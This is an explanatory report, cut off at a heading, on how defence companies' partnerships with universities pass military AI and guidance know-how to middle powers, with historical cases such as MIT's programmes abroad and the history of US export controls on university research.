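# How defence companies' partnerships with universities spread military AI to middle powers

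## What joint centres are and what knowledge passes through them

In November 2025 Saab Australia, a subsidiary of the Swedish arms company Saab, agreed to work with Adelaide University on autonomous systems, hypersonics and distributed command and control (directing a force from several linked places instead of one headquarters). The two will share knowledge regularly, do applied research together and place students as interns, as Adelaide University announced in *Defence partnership primed for the future* (2025). They will use the Sovereign Combat Systems Collaboration Centre at Mawson Lakes, in which the Australian Government is a partner, according to EX2's *Saab Australia and Adelaide University sign SPA*.

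The Mawson Lakes facility is a joint centre, a research unit at or with a university that a defence company helps to fund, staff or direct. The company is often a defence prime, a large arms company that contracts directly with governments and integrates whole weapon systems. Some centres work on autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or following an object, without continuous human control. The company and the university may be in different countries, or the company may later sell abroad what a university at home helped to develop. Either way, knowledge useful for weapons can reach another country before any weapons do, and sometimes when no weapons follow.

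### Who pays, who directs, who owns

The company rarely pays the full cost of a joint centre. In 2015, the Singaporean arms and engineering company ST Engineering opened a robotics and autonomy laboratory with Nanyang Technological University (NTU), with S$53 million in funding and support from the state's National Research Foundation, according to Asian Scientist's *ST Engineering & NTU Robotics Lab Backed By US$40 Million Grant* (2015). The foundation runs a scheme for company laboratories on campus. In one of them, Rolls-Royce co-funds the work and its staff mentor university researchers, according to NRF Singapore's *Corporate Laboratories*.

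Company money can also be small next to government money. The University of Melbourne's *Current research projects* (2024) puts current funding from Australia's defence department at A$27.8 million and from the US defence department at A$15.4 million. It names nine projects with companies from two lists of defence firms. Some have little to do with weapons. Boeing's largest disclosed contribution, A$296,531, paid for testing coated surfaces, such as tray tables, for viruses. Others are closer to military AI. Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was paying for work on reinforcement learning (training software by trial and reward) for unmanned vehicles, but the university kept the sum confidential.

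Funders usually have a say in a joint centre's research topics, and sometimes in teaching. In an earlier partnership, Saab and the University of South Australia, since merged into Adelaide University, planned to write curriculum and teaching materials together, rework a master's degree in military systems integration and open new areas for doctoral research.

Companies and universities seldom publish their contracts, so the best guide to who owns the results is the templates. A well-known British set, the Lambert Working Group's *University and business collaboration agreements* (2022), is optional and written for English law. It has seven model contracts for one university and one company. The university owns the results in three, the company owns them in three, and the two divide them in the last. Under the group's *University and business collaboration agreements: model agreement guidance*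 (2018), a company gains more rights as it contributes more money, staff and existing technology. A company that pays the full cost gets at least a free, non-exclusive licence to use the results, but it should pay the full market rate to own them outright and leave the university with no rights to them. Joint ownership seems common in Singapore's corporate laboratories, where about 80 per cent of the projects in one funding scheme expect licensing revenue from jointly created intellectual property, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on percentage of jointly created intellectual properties*.

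Publication rights vary in a similar way. Six of the seven British contracts let academics publish, though the company can ask for a delay and, in exceptional cases, a ban. The seventh, for contract research, forbids publication without the company's permission. That restriction can bring the research under export controls, because export law largely exempts research as "fundamental" only if researchers ordinarily publish it and have accepted no such restriction.

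### Four forms

A company can help to run a centre inside a foreign university. The French defence prime Thales, the French national research centre CNRS and NTU have run CINTRA in Singapore since 2009. Thales announced the centre's renewal for a fourth term as CINTRA entered its fifteenth year. CINTRA researches carbon-based materials, nanostructures and nano-photonics rather than AI, but few arrangements of this kind have lasted longer.

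A company can instead open its own office on or beside a foreign campus, with its own employees and research goals. Lockheed Martin did this in Melbourne with its STELaR Lab, the company's first such laboratory outside America. Farrago (2016), a student publication, reported an investment of A$13 million, partly for scholarships, research projects and internships, and a plan for more than 20 staff within three years. Farrago said the laboratory was on campus, while in the University of Melbourne's *Clarification of the University's relationship with Lockheed Martin*, the vice-chancellor described a centre that the university would support alongside other Australian universities. The difference between location and support matters for tracing knowledge, since a company's employees can work next door to a university for years without passing anything to it.

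In the third arrangement, a domestic company works with a domestic university and later sells the product abroad. This is easy to overlook because no foreigner need be involved at the start. One example is the ST Engineering laboratory at NTU, although its declared uses were airport operations and disaster rescue. Karlstad University's *Cooperation agreement between the University and Saab signed* (2026) reports another, an agreement on education, research and innovation that Saab's missile and munitions business signed in Sweden in August 2026. The same company can therefore be a local partner in one country and a foreign partner in another.

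Lastly, a government can run the laboratory and bring the university in as a side partner. In April 2023 France and Singapore agreed to set up a defence AI laboratory in Singapore. The two defence ministries steer it, and it draws on researchers from CNRS and from a laboratory at the National University of Singapore. *France and Singapore Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (French Ministry of Armed Forces, 2023) lists computer vision, geospatial AI and robust AI among the laboratory's possible subjects. Its outputs are studies and, "if necessary", models or demonstrators.

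South Korea's defence ministry opened a centre with Ajou University in October 2026, the first of five planned regional hubs. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* that the centre will train humanoid and many-legged robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance. Australia founded a Defence Research Centre with industry and universities in August 2026, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026).

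Nobody seems to keep a full count of any of these. The broadest catalogues come from campaign groups that want universities to do less of this work. The Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Conflicted intelligence* (2020), UNA-UK reported in 2022 on British research that could aid autonomous weapons, and the Campaign Against Arms Trade published *Weaponising Universities*. These catalogues are useful for finding cases but are weaker evidence on whether a given project ended up in a weapon, because much more research could help build a weapon than has done so.

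### What an autonomous military system needs

Suppose an army wants a drone that can find a vehicle and keep following it after the radio link fails. The drone needs sensors that give a usable picture through rain, dust and smoke. Recognition software has to pick out the vehicle and classify it, and tracking software has to follow it as it moves. Navigation keeps the drone on course, if necessary without satellite positioning. Beyond the individual drone, decision-support software combines reports from many sources and helps a commander assign tasks. Somebody then has to test all this in conditions close to real use and integrate it with a weapon, so that software, drone and munition work as one system.

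*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, groups the functions slightly differently, into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and monitoring of the machine's own condition. Targeting-relevant AI, which attracts the most concern, is software that helps to detect, classify, track or prioritise objects that may be attacked.

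Armies already use parts of this. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, and states that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself. It later reports that Russia has already fielded fully autonomous systems, so the conclusion depends heavily on how autonomy is defined. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also found that AI helped with separate functions while people still did part of the finding, selecting and attacking.

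A reader can learn a lot about recognition, tracking and navigation from open papers. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, points out that American weapons used automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades before modern AI. Researchers test general computer-vision models on public benchmarks, but problems arise when the models are used outside the laboratory. The best object detectors that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Camera-based navigation works best for aircraft that fly high and can compare the ground with plentiful satellite images, while low-flying drones have no equivalent images.

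Data for military AI is scarcer than methods. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and no military has anything comparable for unfamiliar battlefields. Even the richest armed forces struggle with the data they have. In 2024, the manager of a US Army AI programme said its data was scattered and unlabelled.

Reading is an even poorer substitute for testing. Engineers describe a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates another. Enemies also use decoys, smoke and disguises, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Expensive American drones did badly in Ukraine at first, and some firms recovered by developing and testing at the front.

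Decision support depends on users in much the same way. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. According to Bondar and Mande, it grew one application at a time in response to requests from units.

Suppliers guard integration most closely. When India bought the French Rafale fighter, France withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare suite, so India needs French authorisation to fit its own weapons (Gupta 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*).

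A university centre working alone will therefore tend to be strong on recognition and navigation and weak on data, test ranges and integration. A company can fill those gaps if it chooses to, which is the main reason its presence might matter. However, a recipient may not need a prime's deepest knowledge to gain a real benefit if narrow functions are cheap and useful enough. Steckler cites guidance modules that a Ukrainian firm supplies for $300 a drone, and an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although precision stays low.

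### What can cross a border

Published results spread most easily. Researchers in Rabat can read a paper on making an object detector cope with fog as easily as those in Paris, so a joint centre adds little beyond advice on which papers are worth reading.

Code and trained models can move almost as fast, since a trained detector is a file, but they transfer less understanding. A recipient may be able to run a model but not retrain it for new terrain. Gupta argues that the recipient also inherits a foreign team's training data and design assumptions.

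Data is a separate resource, and its owners control access to it. In September 2026 Ukraine gave British companies access to wartime data for developing drone AI through the Avengers AI Labs platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Here the country at war supplied the data to the established arms producer.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from practice and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched many field trials may sense that a detector is about to fail in low sun but struggle to explain why. Scholars have argued for decades over how far the need for tacit knowledge limits the spread of weapons, but contract drafters take it seriously. The British guidance lists know-how among each side's contributions to a project and advises the parties to name the individuals on whom success depends. Lawyers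 call the transfer of controlled knowledge through teaching, conversation, email or shared files "intangible technology transfer", and it involves no physical goods for customs officers to inspect.

Trained people carry some of the other kinds of knowledge with them. About 40 graduates of Finland's Aalto University now work at Saab, according to the university's *Saab partnership building expertise that lasts* (2026), and Saab employs 290 people in Finland. Whether Finland or Sweden, Saab's home country, gains more depends on where those graduates work and what they work on. Every scholarship and internship raises the same question, because a student trained at a foreign company's expense may go home or join the company.

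### Which states are middle powers

Here, a middle power means a state with substantial military and industrial means, but well short of those of the United States or China. Scholars dispute the term. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, find that classifications typically draw on material and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and how a state describes itself. They use a narrower test, under which an AI middle power hosts no developer of frontier models but has some influence over how others deploy them. This test suits their subject, regulation, and includes Kenya and Nigeria because of the rules those countries are drafting, but it is a poor guide to which states can build weapons.

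Gupta's definition of middle powers fits the military question more closely. It covers countries that are large enough to have serious military AI ambitions but lack the resources to own the whole chain of chips, models and cloud computing. Her main examples are India, South Korea and Indonesia.

The states at issue in the recent university cases are South Korea, Türkiye, Israel, Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Morocco. Singapore is tiny and very well equipped, Morocco buys most of its major weapons abroad, and South Korea, Türkiye and Israel are substantial arms exporters, so they appear as both suppliers and recipients. Britain, France and Sweden are middle powers by many definitions, but they matter here mostly because they are home to the companies or universities that supply the knowledge.

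### How far a case has got

Most public evidence on joint centres comes from the parties' own announcements, and they have an incentive to sound ambitious. Five stages help to separate what they intend from what they have done.

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Announced | The parties have signed or published an intention to work together |
| Staffed | Identifiable people are at work, with money and a place to do it |
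| Prototype | They have built something that runs, at least in a trial |
| Fielded | A military uses it |
| Exported | Another country has received it |

Many cases show no visible progress beyond the first row. The University of Melbourne and the British defence technology company QinetiQ signed a memorandum to "pursue" opportunities in fields that include autonomous systems and robotics. Saab (2026) announced a long-term framework with the Kyiv School of Economics for research on drones and microelectronics. At an arms fair in Baku, officials signed a memorandum on higher education, training and research for the defence industry, according to APA's *Memorandum on defense industry signed within framework of ADEX-2026* (2026).

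A signature of this kind commits the parties to very little. Under the British guidance, heads of terms, the short document that sets out principles before a contract, are generally not binding, apart from clauses on matters such as confidentiality, negotiating costs and governing law. The parties may therefore be free to abandon the research but still have to keep the talks confidential. *Protecting your intellectual property*, from EPSRC, Britain's engineering research funder, sets a much fuller minimum for a working agreement, covering management, funding and liabilities, intellectual property, publication and confidentiality, and what happens if a party defaults. A memorandum that leaves these open shows that the two institutions want to be publicly associated, and perhaps that they will negotiate later.

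Some joint centres go as far as developing prototypes. Thales and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency signed a memorandum in 2022, and by 2025 they had a joint laboratory and had co-developed algorithms to help existing combat systems deal with drones. This is good evidence that their work reached the prototype stage, but it does not show that Singapore's forces were using the algorithms. The partnership also named no university.

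A centre that looks stuck at "announced" may have progressed much further, because partners have more reason to publish nothing after the opening ceremony as the work becomes more sensitive. The University of Newcastle's *Current defence-related research grants, investment and sponsorships*, a September 2024 disclosure from Australia, covers 12 defence-funded projects and withholds one as commercial in confidence.

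## Aircraft and missile engineering taught abroad, 1950 to 1976

In 1949 President Truman promised to share American scientific and industrial progress with poorer countries. Officials hoped that engineers trained in American methods would make those countries richer and keep them from siding with the Soviet Union. Most governments asked for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do the teaching. MIT was also the 14th-largest US military contractor for research, development and testing around 1969, so it had much of the weapons knowledge that a foreign university would now seek from a defence company.

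MIT's engineers believed their way of teaching would work anywhere. In a 1960 letter, the dean of engineering, Gordon Brown, and his colleagues described MIT's essence as research, graduate training and undergraduate teaching in one place, so that new findings quickly reached the classroom. They called this an "exportable quantity", according to Kargon and Leslie in *Translating American Models of the Technical University to India and South Korea*. In *Exporting MIT*, the same two historians criticise the idea, arguing that Brown and his colleagues expected poorer countries to advance by copying richer ones and saw local politics and customs as obstacles.

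### Brazil

Brazil came closest to what the Americans hoped for. An air force officer, Casimiro Montenegro Filho, wanted an aeronautical school modelled on MIT. Richard Smith, an MIT professor of aeronautics, drew up the plan in 1945 and became the first rector of the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (ITA), which the government formally established in 1950. The air force built a research centre beside it in São José dos Campos. ITA graduates worked there with the French designer Max Holste on a small transport aircraft, the Bandeirante, which first flew in October 1968. The government founded the aircraft maker Embraer in August 1969 to produce it, with the ITA graduate Ozires Silva as president.

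Embraer built an Italian jet under licence, then designed and exported its own military trainer, the Tucano. Brazil therefore reached the last of the five stages, but slowly, as the Tucano first flew in 1980, 35 years after Smith's plan. MIT contributed mostly at the start. The air force ran the school and the research centre and placed the first large order for the Bandeirante, so graduates could work on aircraft without leaving the country.

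### India

India had no comparable employer. The Indian Institute of Technology at Kanpur opened in 1960, and MIT led a group of nine American universities that advised it until 1972. The US aid agency spent $14.5 million on the project, 122 American academics worked at Kanpur, and 47 of its staff trained in the United States. The Americans brought textbooks, examinations set by the teachers themselves and a curriculum built on basic science. In 1963 they also brought an IBM computer on a chartered plane (Bassett, 2009, *Aligning India in the Cold War Era*).

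Kanpur quickly succeeded as an academic institution. The planners also wanted an Indian version of the electronics firms that had grown up around MIT and Stanford, but this failed. Kanpur's staff and the state government discussed an industrial park in 1966, but a brick-making firm had leased the land and the matter stalled in the courts. Local manufacturers bought machines and know-how from abroad and saw little use for academic consultants. Graduates in aeronautical engineering, computing and materials were overqualified for the jobs available in India.

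As of 1971, most graduates had stayed in India. Of the 840 students with first degrees, a quarter had gone abroad to continue their studies, as had a fifth of the 576 with master's degrees. None of the 111 people with Kanpur doctorates had taken a job abroad, which Leslie and Kargon attribute to the best candidates having already left for American universities. Later figures for emigration are much higher. Close to half of all graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology were living outside India by the early 2000s, and up to four-fifths of Kanpur's computer scientists went on to the United States.

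The American curriculum is not solely to blame, because the total also includes graduates of institutes in the group sponsored by the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. However, those institutes had moved towards Kanpur's curriculum by the 1970s, so comparing them with Kanpur does not fully isolate the American curriculum's effect.

Norman Dahl, who had led the Kanpur programme, later concluded that the institute had been irrelevant to India's industrial and social progress. According to Bassett, American aid stopped abruptly in 1972, when the two governments fell out over the crisis in East Pakistan, but the personal and technical ties survived and later helped to build India's software industry. India therefore gained in computing, which Kanpur's first director had made central to the institute's plans, but lost many of its best engineers.

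A second Indian school, at Pilani, kept more of its people. The industrialist G.D. Birla wanted engineers for factories, and with money from the Ford Foundation he persuaded MIT to help. Pilani's students spent months working inside companies as part of their degrees, with professors posted alongside them. Of the first 20 staff sent to America for advanced training, 16 came back and stayed. Pilani's graduates were more likely to join Indian firms than graduates of the government institutes were. Several of the MIT professors who had worked on Kanpur thought the Pilani project was beneath MIT and wanted the university to have no official connection with it.

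South Korea tried to create demand for researchers as well as a supply of them. In 1966 it used American money to set up the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a contract research institute rather than a university. Its American partner, the Battelle Memorial Institute, screened 866 Koreans with advanced degrees who were living abroad. KIST's director persuaded 32 to come home, 23 of them from the United States. Battelle surveyed Korean industry to learn what companies would pay for, and trained the recruits in Ohio to meet clients' deadlines. Kargon and Leslie present this as a deliberate answer to a problem India shared, that the best students went abroad and found no suitable work to return to.

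### Iran

The Shah of Iran founded the Arya-Mehr University of Technology in Tehran in 1965 and wanted it to become an Iranian MIT. Gordon Brown helped to plan a second campus at Isfahan, organised around national problems such as energy and materials instead of the usual departments. In 1974 Arya-Mehr and MIT drafted an agreement to train an engineering elite for Iran. Oil money made the relationship attractive to MIT too, and its staff proposed a $50 million energy research association that Iran would pay for.

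MIT's $1.3 million contract to train nuclear engineers for Iran came close to weapons work. Iran's atomic energy organisation was to choose the engineers, 30 a year for two years. Students and staff protested, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the contract in an article subtitled "Bombs for the Shah". Brown replied that others would supply the training if MIT refused, and that MIT could at least teach the Iranians to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Weizenbaum doubted that insiders had so much influence, since joining a club often means adopting its rules.

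MIT's critics did not know that the Draper Laboratory, which had grown out of MIT and was the world's leading centre for missile guidance, was negotiating a separate contract to provide a comparable facility for the Iranian university. Leslie and Kargon mention the negotiation only briefly, and there is evidence of talks but not of a laboratory. The project had not reached "announced" on the scale used here.

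The 1979 revolution discredited Brown's argument about values. The university became a centre of revolutionary student activity, and 213 of its 230 academics left, 102 of them for the United States. One of the students sent to MIT became minister of science, and other students from that group entered government at every level. The new rulers split the university into Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and Isfahan University of Technology. Both became substantial research universities with several of the centres MIT's advisers had imagined.

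Isfahan also became home to Iran's main missile, aircraft, munitions and chemical weapons plants. Factories and a university in the same city may share staff, but Leslie and Kargon trace no graduate or design from one to the other, so the shared location is only weak evidence of a link. They do show that a supplier could not choose who would later employ the people it had trained.

### How inertial navigation works

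The Draper Laboratory's speciality, inertial navigation, is the closest precedent for today's argument about autonomy. An inertial navigator calculates a vehicle's position without any outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. Accelerometers measure the forces that change the vehicle's speed, and gyroscopes track the directions in which the accelerometers point. A computer corrects for gravity, adds up the accelerations over time to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the distance travelled from a known starting point.

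The weakness of inertial navigation is that small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the error in position after time *t* is about ½*bt*² over short periods. An error of one ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity puts the estimated position about 44 metres off after five minutes. On longer journeys, drift in the gyroscopes matters more. A drift of a hundredth of a degree per hour adds roughly a kilometre of error for every hour of flight.

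The demands on a navigation system depend on the vehicle. A submarine needs one that stays accurate for weeks. A ballistic missile needs it mainly for the few minutes when the engine burns, but the system must withstand strong acceleration and vibration, and the missile's speed when the engine cuts out largely determines where it lands. An error of one metre per second at that moment can move the point of impact by a few hundred metres. The missile also needs guidance, the calculation that turns position and speed into steering commands.

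MIT's engineers moved between these uses. Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT began with gunsights for anti-aircraft guns, which led to its first experiments in inertial navigation. One of Draper's students described these experiments in a 1940 doctoral thesis. By 1968 the navy had flown its Poseidon missile with guidance designed by the laboratory, according to the laboratory's own history (Draper, 2019). The laboratory also built and tested the first inertial navigation system for ships and designed the guidance for the Apollo moon missions. Many of its key Apollo engineers had earlier worked on the Titan and Polaris missiles.

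This was a sensitive subject at MIT well before any engineers came from Taiwan. In October 1969, after months of argument, MIT's president announced that the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). The laboratory later separated from MIT and took Draper's name, but hundreds of MIT students continued to work, study or do research there. Official descriptions of that work could be bland. *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* compares MIT's catalogue, which offered students guidance and control of "aerospace and marine vehicles", with the laboratory's 1979 annual report, which listed Trident and cruise missiles.

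### The engineers from Taiwan

In 1975 a group of 15 Taiwanese engineers arrived at MIT's Center for Advanced Engineering Study on a two-year contract. They took classes and built an inertial navigator. The official aim was to raise the technological level of Taiwan's industry by teaching the engineers to design and market sophisticated electronic hardware.

Reports differed on who employed the engineers. In early March 1976, The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Training* reported that an MIT official, Paul Brown, said they came from National Taiwan University. By mid-April the newspaper was reporting that they came from the Chung Shan institute, a research laboratory funded by Taiwan's defence ministry, and would return there when the programme ended in December. The April account is better because it names the institute's funder and the engineers' destination, and because it followed a campus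 committee's inquiry that changed the committee's understanding of the facts. The engineers may have had earlier ties to the university, which would explain the first account, but where they were returning matters more for what the training could lead to.

Chiang Kai-shek had ordered the creation of the Chung Shan institute shortly after China's first nuclear test in 1964, to develop and produce military technology, including missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Taiwan Missile Overview*. The physicist Wu Ta-you, who criticised the institute's nuclear plans at the time, recalled an early scheme to train staff at foreign contractors' plants and bring them home when the contractors delivered the equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's Nuclear Energy Policies*. His account concerns nuclear work,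 not guidance, but it suggests that sending engineers to MIT was consistent with the institute's approach.

MIT officials' defences of the programme were not entirely consistent. Its news office denied that the visitors were learning to develop missile guidance. The programme's administrator said that the navigator they were designing was useful only for aircraft and ships, then conceded that the technology could have military applications. Paul Brown had already said that navigators guide boats, aircraft and missiles. He added that the choice of project "wasn't very important", because the purpose was to teach the engineers how to develop technically advanced industry.

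The administrator was probably right about the device, since a navigator built for an aircraft would be unlikely to work well if installed unmodified in a ballistic missile, which has different accelerations, vibration and accuracy requirements. But Brown's remark supplied most of the students' argument. If the project was a way to teach general skills, the engineers would take those skills home whatever they had built. Anyone who makes an inertial navigator has to calibrate the sensors, align them before departure, measure their drift and write software to correct the errors. A missile designer has to do all of this and solve further problems as well.

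Some of the students overstated their argument. One told reporters that the programme mainly aimed to produce people who could assemble nuclear warheads, which has little to do with navigation. Ken Flamm, a graduate student on the campus committee, told a meeting of nearly 300 people that Taiwan had clearly stated its intention to build nuclear missiles, but Taiwan's government denied any such intention. Flamm had better evidence for doubting the programme's commercial purpose. He cited an MIT professor and two of the engineers, who thought it unlikely that they would ever found a successful business on what they had learned.

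In 1972 American intelligence agencies judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, though they doubted that it would build a stockpile. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes that estimate with other declassified records. By June 1976 some American intelligence officials also suspected the Chung Shan institute of developing a medium-range missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

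### Why the programme ended early

Opposition to the programme grew at MIT through the spring. A former MIT student from Taiwan had attended a meeting against the programme with a Taiwanese official and photographed people there, and critics accused Taiwan's government of spying on campus. The student government organised a forum and polling on the programme (*The UA news*, The Tech, 1976). Three days later The Tech, the student newspaper, ran an article headlined *Viewpoints on Taiwan issue are frozen*. By June a few politicians had joined the professors who wanted the engineers' training to stop, but the engineers had already learned so much that it was probably too late to withhold much.

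The programme was over by 30 July, about five months early. It is unclear who ended it. The headline in The Tech, *Taiwan training over; recasting infeasible* (1976), suggests that somebody had tried to redesign the course and failed. MIT had its own reasons to stop, since it had already given up missile guidance contracts under pressure from its students and staff.

Pressure from Washington is also plausible. In July, American embassies were reporting that Taiwan was trying to buy a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons. But the US government's formal protest came in September, after the MIT programme had ended, and it concerned reprocessing. Burr's records for that summer show that the US government was worried about Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, but none of the exchanges he describes from those months is about navigation. One can say only that the two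 concerns overlapped, and that officials worried about Taiwan's nuclear ambitions had good reason to worry about navigation too.

The US government had not yet decided how far export controls should apply to university teaching, and did so only in the years that followed. The dispute therefore depended on what MIT would agree to teach and the government would tolerate.

### What Taiwan built afterwards

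Nobody seems to have published an account of what the 15 engineers did after they left, so any judgement about the training has to be based on what their employer built.

In 1976 the Chung Shan institute began a programme for short-range missiles. It finished the plans for its Ching Feng missile in 1979 and displayed the missile in a parade in 1981. A US government paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library described Taiwan's work on short-range surface-to-surface missiles as "still in its infancy", so engineers who understood navigation would have been valuable recruits. They were due to return to the institute just as it needed them, which suggests that their training was connected to the missile programme.

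Other explanations for the missile's origins are better supported, however. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the Ching Feng resembled the American Lance missile and may have drawn on Israeli technology. Taiwan's Hsiung Feng anti-ship missile, which its military said it had tested successfully in 1978, came from the Israeli Gabriel. Complete foreign designs would have saved the institute far more work than a course in building a navigator. The training may have helped its staff understand or adapt those designs, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The MIT programme therefore counts as staffed and, if the engineers finished their navigator, as a prototype. Taiwan's missiles went further, but there is not enough evidence to credit them to the programme.

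In 1982 the United States persuaded Taiwan to cancel the Tien Ma, a longer-range missile meant to carry a nuclear warhead, but it could not take away the skills the engineers had already brought home from MIT.

The course taught engineers to build a navigator in 1976, but it did not make Taiwan independent in the most demanding parts of the technology, such as manufacturing the best components. Kung Chia-cheng, who led the institute from 2003 to 2007, wrote in a memoir that it needed high-precision gyroscopes for later versions of the Hsiung Feng, and that the United States refused to sell them. The institute instead found a Taiwanese engineer who had worked for an American defence company that designed gyroscopes for nuclear submarines, according to the Taipei Times. This account is one former official's recollection.

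## Why open university research was left outside export control, 1976 to 2011

On 4 February 1976, a panel of Pentagon advisers sent the defence secretary a study of how technology spreads between countries. It became known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments, who led the work. The argument that followed ended nine years later, when the US government left most university research outside export control, the law that requires a licence before sensitive goods or knowledge can pass to foreigners. That decision still determines how much of a joint centre's work a foreign student or partner can see without a licence.

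### Know-how before hardware

For the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), Bucy's task force set up four groups, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, with members from industry and government but none from universities. All four concluded that the United States had to control design and manufacturing know-how above all. A country that buys a finished product gains what the product can do but seldom learns much by taking it apart, whereas know-how lets it go on to make better products, and the supplier cannot take that know-how back.

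Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The highest were complete factories, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchange with continuing contact, and training in high-technology areas. Ordinary product sales, sales literature and trade exhibits came near the bottom. The members drew the order from experience rather than measurement and admitted it was arbitrary, but their explanation is persuasive. In a close relationship, the receiver can ask a question, try the answer, get stuck and ask again, often for several years.

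They also thought the receiver needed a clear, funded goal, skilled people working on it directly, and a supply of parts, instruments and machinery. Brazil's air force had provided all of these at São José dos Campos, but the Kanpur institute gave India only the skilled people.

Both sides of the later dispute could use these findings. Universities could point out that the task force thought applied research much less important than manufacturing know-how. Their critics could reply that a joint centre combines training with continuing contact and often resembles a joint venture, so it uses several of the most effective methods at once. The task force worried about citizens of Communist countries training at American institutes, partly because the people involved might not realise that export law applied to them. It paid much less attention to other countries, which it treated mainly as places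 from which know-how might leak to the Soviet bloc. The study therefore gave little guidance on the question MIT was about to face, whether a friendly government might use the training to develop its own weapons.

### Security by accomplishment

By 1982 some people in Washington wanted tighter controls on open science to stop the Soviet Union from learning from it. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel to examine the idea. Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist who had led Cornell University, chaired it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

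*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies study usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it relevant to weapons, and had given some exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But the Corson panel found a strong consensus that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. It seriously doubted that the Soviet Union could soon turn open science into direct military gains.

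The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. Secrecy slows a rival, but it also slows the country that imposes it, because scientists advance by reading and criticising one another's results and because American universities attracted talented people from all over the world. Controls would make the United States less secure if losing discoveries set it back more than losing information set back the Soviet Union. The panel also doubted that controls would work, because information available inside the United States was in practice available abroad and universities had no way to monitor where people and papers went.

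Corson's panel still wanted some limits. It would restrict unclassified university research only if the technology met four conditions together:

- it was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or it had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit;
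- the United States was the only source, or the other friendly sources guarded it equally well.

An algorithm that tracks vehicles in video would easily meet the first two conditions today, but it would usually fail the last because researchers in many countries publish similar work.

For the few projects that met all four criteria, the panel proposed mild measures. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from taking part, while leaving them free to attend classes and enter the buildings. It could also ask to see papers 60 days in advance and request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel proposed the ban on taking part because its greatest worry about campuses was the know-how that a visitor gains from a long stay on a research project.

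The panel did not study poorer countries, although it warned that transfers to them might in time overshadow the Soviet problem and asked for further research. This is a serious gap for this report, because the finding that universities leaked little was about the Soviet Union, a superpower with its own laboratories and weapons industry. A middle power might gain more from the same openness because it has more to learn, or less because it has fewer factories that can use the knowledge, and the panel had no evidence either way.

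### Classification as the means of control

President Reagan settled the policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work.

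Classification gives researchers clear notice. An agency has to consider it before awarding funding, and a university that dislikes secrecy can refuse the project, as most did at the time. But export control can apply to information that nobody has marked, so researchers may have to work out for themselves whether they need a licence. The directive was also more permissive than Corson's panel, because it left out the panel's mild measures for sensitive but unclassified work.

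Physicists welcomed the directive. AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in the magazine Physics Today, called it a milestone in an argument that had begun with the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was suspicious of the directive's last phrase, which allowed restrictions on unclassified research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". A covering memorandum to Cabinet officers had stressed that agencies kept these powers. The suspicion was reasonable, since the directive repealed none of the export control laws Congress had passed.

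The directive also covers only federally funded research, so a company-funded project has to rely on the export regulations themselves for any exemption. The directive's drafters agreed with Corson's panel that universities had been a minor source of leaks, but added that "a more significant problem may well develop" as partnerships between government, universities and industry grew. Later administrations kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it in November 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and Ashton Carter did so for the Pentagon in May 2010, according to the University of Oregon.

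### The legal test

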